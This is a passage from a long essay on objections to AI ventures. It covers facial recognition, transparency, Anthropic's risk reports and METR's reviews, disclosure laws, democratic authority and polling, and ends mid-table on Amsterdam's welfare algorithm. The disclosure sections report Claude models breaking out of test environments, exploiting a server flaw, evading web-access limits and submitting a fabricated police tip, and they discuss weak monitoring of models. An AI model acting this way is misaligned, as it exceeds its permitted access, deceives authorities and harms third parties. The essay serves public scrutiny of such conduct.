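Da Hora (2026), in *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, applies the critics' argument to facial recognition, which police forces and governments already use. She explains that a typical system marks five points on a face, warps it into a standard pose and reduces it to a faceprint, in her example a list of 512 numbers. Two faces count as a match if the difference between their lists is within a threshold set in advance.

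Da Hora thinks the basic harm of facial recognition would remain even if its error rates were equal across groups, though she accepts that the disparities most critics point to matter. In her view, the harm is that an institution treats a list of numbers computed from someone's face as the authority on who they are, and the person has no say in the terms. She cites Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police held for thirty hours after a false match. When he told an officer that he was not the man in the picture, the officer replied, "The computer says it's you."

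A reformer could also cite this case, because more accurate software might have spared Williams, and so might a rule that police need other evidence before an arrest. The case supports da Hora's argument only if it involves a wrong that would remain if the match were correct. She would say that the score still counts for more than the person's word. But a guilty man who says "that's not me" has no obvious right to have the police believe him.

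Her argument is more persuasive about compulsion. She objects to making people submit their faces to cross a border, claim welfare or avoid suspicion, when they can't choose the terms and the errors fall mostly on those the software serves worst. Someone who unlocks her own phone with her face is in a very different position. She does not object to all measurement or think that identifying people is wrong in itself.

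Da Hora also answers the defence, made by Clearview and others, that facial recognition helps to catch criminals and find victims. She grants that these cases are real but says that they serve to justify a permanent system running on whole populations. She adds that the people who build and run such systems are not those watched most closely. Both replies have merit, but they depend partly on how the technology is used. A police force could search for a single face after a serious crime without scanning crowds, and a legislature could give the people affected a say.

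Da Hora would still object, because an institution would be turning faces into data and acting on a score. One of the alternatives she suggests is digital credentials that people hold themselves and disclose selectively. A credential also stands in for a person, as a list of numbers does, but its holder decides when to show it. That suggests much of her objection is to who controls the data, which some reforms could change.

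## What can transparency change?

People can't refuse a system they have never heard of, so anyone who objects to an AI venture's purpose needs some openness to begin with. But disclosure changes a venture only if four things happen:

- Someone reveals the fact that matters.
- Someone outside the venture understands it.
- That person objects.
- Somebody who shares the objection has the power to act.

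DeepNude was a simpler case than most. Within days, journalists described the app, readers could see what it was for, many of them were appalled, and its creator shut it down.

### How disclosure fails

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) describes ten limits to the idea that people can govern a system once they can see inside it. Several of these limits explain why disclosure often fails to bring about change.

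A company can hide a fact by publishing too much. Ananny and Crawford give the example of an organisation that answers a request for its records by printing all of them, so anyone looking for the incriminating page has to search hundreds of reams of paper. Published code and training data can also go out of date, because a system that keeps learning may soon behave differently.

Even people with full access to an AI system may not understand it. When Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, its engineers could inspect the whole system and still could not say exactly where the fault was. Outsiders usually have less access, time and training.

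People who understand what is disclosed may not object to it. *Seeing without knowing* points out that transparency leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and decide whether it matters. *Transparent to whom* (2018) concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience, and some audiences are not critical. The notices in the mulching satire served as advertising, and an honest audit of the phone-monitoring app would mostly reassure jealous customers that it worked.

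The most serious problem with transparency is that people who can see a practice may lack the power to stop it. Shame works only on organisations that bad publicity can hurt. Ananny and Crawford mention that data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far survived every call for transparency. If a practice continues after everyone has seen it, people may just become more cynical.

Ananny and Crawford still want openness, but they use each limit of transparency to work out what else accountability requires. They suggest asking whether anyone should build a system at all if even people with a full view of it can't explain its failures.

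### Performance, risk and purpose

A company can be open about how well its product works, what could go wrong, or what the venture is for and why that is worth doing. Amsterdam, for example, was unusually open about how well its welfare algorithm performed.

Facts about a system's performance rarely help someone who objects to its purpose. Clearview's error rates, for example, have no bearing on whether it may collect photos of people's faces without their consent. The exception is a product that cannot do what its seller claims. Honest reports of well-run tests could ruin a company that says it can identify terrorists by their faces.

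Openness about purpose is more useful to these critics, but it gives them no power. Mechanize announced on its website that it wanted to automate the whole economy. Its critics understood this and criticized it, but the company carried on.

Openness about risk can support either kind of objection. If a company admits that its product might kill people, some will conclude that it should take more care and others that it should stop. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models, now face this question in practice because some of their own staff describe the danger in extreme terms.

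### What Anthropic's employees said

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He wrote in posts that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Two people still at Anthropic publicly backed parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was speaking for himself, added that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

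Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon explained that fear further, saying that staff at Anthropic believe no rival would act as responsibly as they do, so the safest outcome is for them to get there first. Nolan reports that people at both companies also hope more powerful models will work out how to make their successors safe.

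Commercial pressure explains why a company continues but does not justify it. Fear of rivals might justify continuing if Anthropic's presence makes the outcome safer than its absence would. That depends on whether Anthropic makes other companies more careful or just makes them hurry, and we can't learn which from an honest estimate of the danger. The hope that AI will solve the problem relies on models whose reliability is in doubt. So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, is unsure whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you would build it more safely than others. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

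Readers had trouble judging the posts. In *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) note that critics suspect the companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours them. VandeHei and Allen call the warnings impossible to validate but think it would be reckless to ignore them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation. That is strong evidence that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the chance of extinction.

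The posts did produce objections. Coxon's resignation had over 115 million views within days. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport doesn't believe that Anthropic or OpenAI can build superintelligence, but he calls the employees' apparent willingness to take such a risk his "last straw" and says that outsiders should intervene. Coxon's complaint went beyond safety. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, which in Lazar's terms is an objection to their authority.

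OpenAI and Anthropic did change some things. Over the summer, models from both companies broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computers, and both paused some work while they investigated. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that Anthropic promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". But neither company gave up its goal. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had started training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

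Anthropic also sold shares to the public in November, raising about $81 billion in what the Associated Press called the biggest such offering ever. Investors could read the warnings, but they are unlikely to act on them because they profit if the company keeps going.

### METR's review

Most outsiders can't check a frontier company's account of its own risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has seen more than most. It reviewed parts of the 186-page risk report that Anthropic published in August 2026. A reader's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment, meaning models that act on aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

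METR assessed whether Anthropic had good grounds for calling the risk "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

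Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards or its success in training models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Anthropic's business is to make its models more capable, so the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as the company succeeds.

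The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If they are right, even someone who read all 186 pages of the public report would have thought too highly of the monitoring.

METR had much greater access for its next assessment, which concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic sets that threshold itself and had changed it since its previous risk report.

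METR could share its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the report discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Withholding it is convenient for a business with competitors, but someone who fears a race to superintelligence also has reason to want it withheld. Ananny and Crawford recall that Leonardo da Vinci refused to publish his submarine designs because he feared evil men would use them for murder at sea.

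Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared resident evaluators like METR's to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no. Some METR staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. A bank supervisor, by contrast, has legal authority to order a bank to change what it does.

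Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to evade oversight. METR has repeatedly published findings that Anthropic probably did not welcome, including its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. But Gyges is right that METR's power is limited. It can help the public understand the risk, but somebody else has to act on it.

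### Late disclosure

Companies sometimes discover failures only because they are preparing to show their records to someone else. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts to find them. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Without an outside reviewer to prepare for, it might have found the fourth incident later.

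A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported more cases. Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that should have required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, told each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

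One of the forms was a homicide tip that Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, submitted in July to a Philadelphia police site for unsolved murders. The model had seen nobody, but it wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The site marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

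The police have a fair complaint. If an officer had taken the tip seriously, the two-month delay could have wasted a lot of police work or troubled an innocent person. Some of the delay came from Anthropic not knowing what its model had done, and a stricter duty to disclose cannot fix that unless the company also monitors its models more closely.

In this case disclosure did lead to action. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and IANS reports that the White House directed AI companies to secure their systems. These are sensible process reforms, but someone who thinks nobody should be building such models would welcome them and still object to building the models.

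### What the law requires

Anthropic published much of this voluntarily, but the law now requires some disclosure from all the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and its strictest rules apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year. These companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the authorities within 24 hours. The false police tip would probably not have counted as a critical safety incident,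 because the definition centres on deaths, injuries and models that deceive their own developers.

The California act also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job involves assessing or managing these risks. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or managers. The act probably would not have protected Coxon, because he worked on training models and took his concerns to social media. An employee who thinks the whole enterprise is too dangerous would have to present that belief as a specific danger.

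New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. The act has no whistleblower protections of its own, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law.

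The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. Much of this information goes to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and never reaches the public. Unlike METR, the Commission can fine these developers (since August 2026) and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The EU's general whistleblower protections now also cover people who report breaches of the act.

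None of these laws makes a developer justify its aim. California asks for a model's intended uses, and the EU asks what tasks the developer means it to perform. A company could answer "research, writing and programming" to both and never explain why it should try to build superintelligence. (The EU separately bans a few uses of AI outright, but that is a judgement by legislators, and companies don't have to argue their case.)

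Anthropic has offered some justification for operating as a frontier AI company. The contents that Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report* include a section on the benefits of its doing so. A law could require every developer to publish such an argument and the evidence for it. Critics could then dispute specific claims, such as that a careful company makes its rivals more careful, but even if they won the argument, a regulator or legislature would still need to act.

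### Why other checks need it

An essay from the Rockefeller Foundation makes the strongest claim for openness: "Without transparency, regulation and accountability are impossible." This is slightly exaggerated, since a legislature can ban undressing apps without seeing their code when what they do is already well known. But the essay also considers what we should expect from AI that works exactly as its makers intend. It argues that before dealing with bias in facial recognition, we need to know whether the technology respects privacy at all. Answering that requires openness about purpose, which many transparency schemes leave out.

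When the objection to a venture is that it is dangerous, regulators need much more than a description of the product. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against rushing to have outsiders "verify" or "audit" AI companies' safety, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on a safety test only because it was trained to pass such tests. She argues that nobody can develop proper standards while the evidence stays private and outsiders have to trust the companies' judgement. If she is right, a government would need that evidence to tell which projects are dangerous enough to stop and which are safe to continue.

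Openness also helps people see whether a flaw is part of the core premise. Critics of Character.AI could argue about whether the company would survive without teenagers, but they could not see its accounts until it went bankrupt. If the figures in its court filings had been public two years earlier, parents, regulators and investors could have had a better-informed argument about which changes the company could afford.

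A company that voluntarily discloses its failures gets bad headlines, while a rival that discloses less may look safer. The Philadelphia police could complain about Anthropic only because Anthropic told them what Claude had done. Legally requiring every developer to disclose failures would reduce this disadvantage, provided that someone checks whether companies that report none really have none to report.

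## Can a democratic decision make an objectionable venture acceptable?

Disclosure is of little use unless somebody has the power to act on it, and in a democracy voters and their representatives have the best claim to that power. Suppose a town asks its residents whether the betting company may open its shop, and 60% vote yes. A neighbour who thinks no business should live off gambling losses has been outvoted. Should he withdraw his objection, or keep it and put up with the shop?

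That depends on what the vote did. There are three possibilities:

- It gave a permission that was missing. If the company wanted to build on common land, doing so without the residents' agreement would have been wrong, and the vote removed that wrong.
- It provided evidence. If most of his neighbours have thought about gambling and see no harm in it, he may have misjudged it.
- It settled a disagreement without showing who was right. The town needed one answer, and voting gave each resident an equal say in it.

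A democratic decision can make a wrongful venture acceptable only by granting a permission whose absence made it wrong. Any evidence the decision provides can at most show that the venture was acceptable all along, and settling the disagreement fairly doesn't change whether the venture is wrong.

A permission counts only if it comes from someone entitled to give it. A town can lease out land that its residents own together, but it cannot agree on a wife's behalf that her husband may secretly read her messages. John Locke thought that a majority could sometimes consent for everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy*, he held that a government may tax people's property only with their consent, which a majority of their representatives could give. But he also thought that nobody can consent to certain things, such as arbitrary rule, so no majority can consent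 to them either. Clearview AI falls somewhere between what a majority can consent to for everyone and what it cannot. Most people accept that a legislature may require a photograph on every driving licence, but it is much less clear that it could hand everybody's holiday pictures to a private company.

### Evidence and fair settlement

The best-known argument that votes are evidence comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of them correct. It assumes that each voter is more likely than not to identify the correct option, that people vote for the option they believe is correct, and that their votes are statistically independent. The chance that the majority is right then approaches certainty as the number of voters grows. If each voter has a 51% chance of being right, the majority is right about 58%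 of the time with 101 voters and about 98% of the time with 10,000. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 99.97% for 10,000 voters, but that would take about 30,000.) If each voter has only a 49% chance, the majority in a large electorate is almost certainly wrong.

Critics accept the mathematics but doubt that real voters meet the assumptions. People talk to each other, follow the same news and share biases, so their votes are far from independent. The theorem also has an implausible consequence. If its conditions held, everyone in the minority would have to conclude that they were mistaken.

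A vote is also better evidence on some questions than on others. The political philosopher Thomas Christiano suggests that citizens should choose a society's aims and leave the means to experts, because people learn a good deal about values from everyday life but very little about policy design. If he is right, a vote is better evidence about whether a world without work would be good than about whether a company can control a superintelligence.

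David Estlund makes a more modest claim about the wisdom of voters in his theory of epistemic proceduralism. He thinks democratic decisions have authority because democracy does better than a random choice, and better than any other system that all reasonable citizens could accept. Experts might do better, but people could reasonably object to any way of choosing them, because those chosen may share the same biases. On this view, authority comes from the procedure, so even a mistaken decision can bind people. Similarly, if a fair trial convicts an innocent woman, the prison officers should normally carry out the sentence, even though she is still innocent.

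Christiano starts from public equality, the principle that people should be able to see that their society treats them as equals. Everyone understands other people's interests imperfectly and with some bias, so nobody can expect others to trust his judgement about how they should all live. Giving everyone an equal say is the only way to make decisions that lets them all see they are treated as equals. A citizen who defies the result because he is sure he is right claims a bigger say than anyone else.

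Both theories give the neighbour a reason not to block the shop's doors, but not a reason to think the shop is a decent business, and he is free to campaign for another vote. A vote to allow a venture also doesn't oblige anyone to run it. Lying to your friends is usually legal, for example, but that doesn't justify it. Even with a mandate from every parliament in the world, the founders of Mechanize would still have to decide whether automating everyone's job was right.

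### The limits of democratic authority

Some democratic decisions create no duty to obey them, or only a negligible one. An internal limit on democratic authority comes from the same principles that give democracy its authority. For Christiano, people should obey a vote because voting treats them as equals. If a city votes to let police use facial recognition only on members of one ethnic group, the decision openly treats some people as inferiors, so it undercuts the reason for obeying it.

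An external limit comes from another moral principle that outweighs the vote's authority without cancelling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a democracy that votes for an unjust war. A citizen may owe it to her fellow citizens to respect the decision and still have a stronger duty to the people her country is about to attack. Similarly, a country might vote to allow undressing apps that worked only on pictures of foreigners. The citizens may have treated each other as equals when they voted, but they would have wronged the foreigners.

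A majority can also lose authority over a group it outvotes every time. Philosophers call such a group a persistent minority, and indigenous peoples within larger states are a common example. Christiano thinks this violates public equality even when the majority means well, because the group can see that its basic interests never prevail. People in a heavily policed district who lose every vote on police surveillance may well have this complaint, but the neighbour who lost only one vote, on the betting shop, does not.

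Some people never get a vote, including foreigners, children and future generations. The problem of deciding who belongs in the electorate is known as the boundary problem. Voting can't easily solve it, because someone would first have to decide who votes on that question.

### Three ventures put to the vote

If a legislature legalised undressing apps by a large majority, the law might protect the developers from prosecution, but it would not make the apps acceptable, because no legislature can give permission on behalf of the women in the photographs. The majority's view would also be poor evidence that the apps are harmless, since its members seldom appear in such pictures. A vote to ban the apps would still matter a great deal, because stopping them doesn't require anyone's permission to be wronged.

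A vote could do more for Mechanize, since reasonable people disagree about whether its aim is good. If citizens debated full automation and voted to allow it, opponents would have good reason to accept the result for now. But on Christiano's view, the legislature might also have to guarantee an income to the people who lost their jobs, because public equality may require an economic minimum. He would also have reason to worry if workers lost so much bargaining power that they were no longer treated as equals in later votes. One country's vote could also put people out of work in many others.

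Part of the objection to building superintelligence is that nobody asked the people at risk, so asking them would answer some of it. Governments already accept risks on behalf of citizens who object, for instance when they license nuclear power stations. But Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is far higher than any risk a regulator would accept from a power station. An American vote would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk. And losing an ordinary vote is tolerable partly because the losers can try again at the next election, but they might never get another chance if a superintelligence escaped human control.

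### Who authorised the AI laboratories?

No electorate has held such a vote, and Lazar asks what democratic authority AI laboratories have for the power they already exercise. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), he rejects the defence that users consent by accepting the terms and conditions, writing that such consent "is not worth the paper it isn't written on". He allows that better forms of consent could play some part. But even a perfect consent form would cover only users, and a dangerous model could harm people who have never used it.

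A laboratory could also reply that it needs no authority, because people in a free country may start a business without asking the voters, and the legislature can step in if it objects. That reply is good for a bakery, and perhaps for the betting shop. It is weaker for a company that sets rules for a very large part of the public or puts everyone's life at risk, because such a company is also deciding for other people.

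In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask whether democracies should allow companies to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They warn that the public may miss its chance to shape this agenda if it does not act now. A vote could give a company the authority to choose the aim of building AGI for everyone, but it could at most provide evidence that the aim is good.

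### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which would give voters a formal role. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until its development has "strong public buy-in".

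The two conditions address different objections. Scientists can judge whether the danger has passed, but their agreement would not show that the public accepts any remaining risk. Public enthusiasm could supply some of the missing permission without making an unsafe system safe. Requiring both is therefore sensible, though the Statement doesn't specify whose buy-in counts, how to measure it or how large a majority is "strong".

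More than 32,000 people soon signed, and by July 2026 the total had passed 71,000, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Such a broad group suggests that the worry crosses party lines. But signatories are self-selected, so the total does not show what most people think.

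*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), recounts a dispute about the conditions. The policy analyst Dean Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signatories had simply opposed ever building superintelligence. The "until proven safe" condition worried him because he couldn't see how the research needed to meet it would go ahead, and he feared that enforcement would require a global body with unchecked power. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of stating a goal early, but a legislature would still need a way to judge when the public has agreed.

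Companies can also try to build public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, remembers people there saying things like "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would be angry and stop them. Any test of public support would have to distinguish people's considered agreement from the effects of good advertising.

### What the polls show

The institute released a poll with the Statement. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, who read a description of "superhuman AI" and the disagreement about it. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% said nobody should ever develop it, and another 34% said developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. Only 16% were happy with normal commercial development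 or faster.

Campaigners have stretched these results. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The figure seems to come from the 5% who wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. If so, Tegmark counted everyone else as an opponent, including people who were unsure or content with ordinary commercial development.

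Respondents also supported proposals that partly conflict. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that in the same poll, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI and 64% supported an immediate pause. Someone could consistently want a pause followed by slow development, but some people may just have agreed with whatever the interviewer proposed, a habit known as acquiescence bias. Hill and Roberts's *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* found it in surveys on other political subjects.

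Of the people who scored highest on a quiz about AI's abilities, 72% were unwilling to see superhuman AI developed under current conditions, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest. This might mean that knowledge increases concern, but the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so people who had read alarming news about AI would have tended to score well.

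By the autumn of 2026 there were several newer polls:

- Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% of voters supported a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.
- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options. It found that 30% of adults wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.
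- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, gives results from 2,140 adults. AI was moving too fast for 64% of them and too slowly for 8%.
- Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, reports that 58% of 1,000 registered voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. Bryson Gillette, the firm behind the institute's poll, ran this one too.

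The share of people who want to stop AI development thus depends heavily on the question asked. Someone who would prefer a slowdown might still support a bill for a pause if the only alternative is to oppose it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published in September, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. But superintelligence is only one part of AI development, so a person could want to never build superintelligence and only slow the rest.

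People may not have the same thing in mind when they judge AI. For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, secondraven repeated one of two conflicting polls from 2025 with 500 Americans, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they were judging different things as "AI". How strongly people feel also matters. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research showing that the public favours strong regulation of AI but ranks it low among the issues that matter to them. The issue has since become more prominent, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten adults consider it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

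These polls are not democratic decisions, because respondents answer in a few minutes, without hearing from each other, and their answers bind no one. Still, the polls make it hard for a laboratory to claim that the public has quietly agreed to superintelligence, and they suggest that the Statement's second condition is unmet. They don't show that most people would vote to give up the possible benefits permanently. In the institute's own poll, 67% thought that solving major scientific problems was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

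### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies have also asked the public directly for its views, and often call this "democratising" AI. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* summarises the researcher Elizabeth Seger's list of what the phrase can mean: letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its benefits, and giving people a say in decisions about it. Only the last concerns control. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues note in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that American parents in the 1950s could buy their children an atomic energy kit with real uranium. Having the kit did not give those children a say in nuclear policy.

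Two experiments from 2023 went further than access. In May, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams with ideas for choosing AI rules democratically. Nearly 1,000 teams from 113 countries applied, and the winners tried methods such as small video discussions with an AI moderator. OpenAI suggested questions about how a model should behave, such as when it should criticise public figures, and said from the start that it did not intend the results to be binding for now.

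Anthropic's experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, had a more direct effect on a model. Together with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. Researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. A small model trained on the public's version did as well in language and mathematics as one trained on the company's, and showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories. Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from this work to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

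These were real gains in how the models behaved, but neither experiment let participants decide whether the company should build them. Someone who thought the chatbot should not exist could have typed that in, but Anthropic had asked for rules and was going to train a model whatever people answered. By contrast, an advisory council that included benefit recipients told Amsterdam's officials that it opposed their welfare algorithm altogether. The company experiments were process reforms and would have done little for a participant who objected to the core premise.

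### The case against more participation

If the problem with these experiments was that the public had too little power, one answer would be to give ordinary people a direct say in many more decisions about AI. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes this for five reasons. He argues that AI doesn't raise a demand for legitimacy that wider participation would meet, that participation duplicates existing institutions, and that it uses up resources in ways that create injustice. He also argues that it is morally short-sighted and creates problems of its own, and that it is the wrong kind of remedy for the injustices that prompt the call for it. He would rather make the existing administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

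His worry about resources would apply to a city that held a public meeting about every algorithm, because retired people and lobbyists would find it easier to attend than a nurse who works nights. One remedy is to choose participants at random and pay them, as some citizens' assemblies do. A wider range of people would then take part, but everyone else would lose their say, and the participants would not answer to voters afterwards.

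Lazar would reject Himmelreich's claim about legitimacy. He points out that governments are responsible for many of the highest-stakes uses of AI, and that states also make technology companies enforce the law by threatening to penalise them if they police their platforms badly. When AI is used to exercise this kind of power, people are entitled to ask who authorised it. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reply more broadly in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, arguing that eight plausible-looking sceptical arguments rest on misconceptions. They also acknowledge that people still disagree about what democratising AI means, and Himmelreich criticises one particular version of it, broad and direct participation.

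The public may share some of his doubts. When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, the most popular answers were scientific organisations and national regulators. The companies building it came fourth. Delegating to experts is compatible with democracy if voters can choose the aim and later take the power back.

Himmelreich's argument is therefore a weaker objection to stopping a venture than his title suggests. Legislatures already exist, and they can vote on whether a company may build superintelligence without consulting citizens on every design decision.

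## What happened when contested public AI systems were opened to scrutiny?

Governments are easier to hold to account than companies because voters can remove the politicians in charge, journalists can demand records and courts can strike down decisions. If oversight can deal with an objection to a system's purpose anywhere, it should be able to in a city like Amsterdam, which spent years trying to build a fair algorithm for checking welfare applications.

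### Smart Check

Dutch officials could learn from a recent scandal in which the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The whole cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

Amsterdam began designing its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the process Smart Check was meant to improve. A caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and sometimes visit their home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a city policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said the city may have "wrongly harassed people" in those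 cases.

Smart Check would replace caseworkers' judgment in choosing whom to investigate. Officials hoped it would flag fewer people and flag more of them correctly. They projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought catching errors early would keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that shows staff how much each piece of information raised or lowered a person's score. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the official public entry for Smart Check, one employee then checked whether a flagged application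 needed investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

Amsterdam's welfare fraud model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the prejudices of the people who had chosen those cases. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* also faults the training data because more than half of the cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

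### Correcting the bias

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, later obtained the results and calculated several measures of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
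| Share it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
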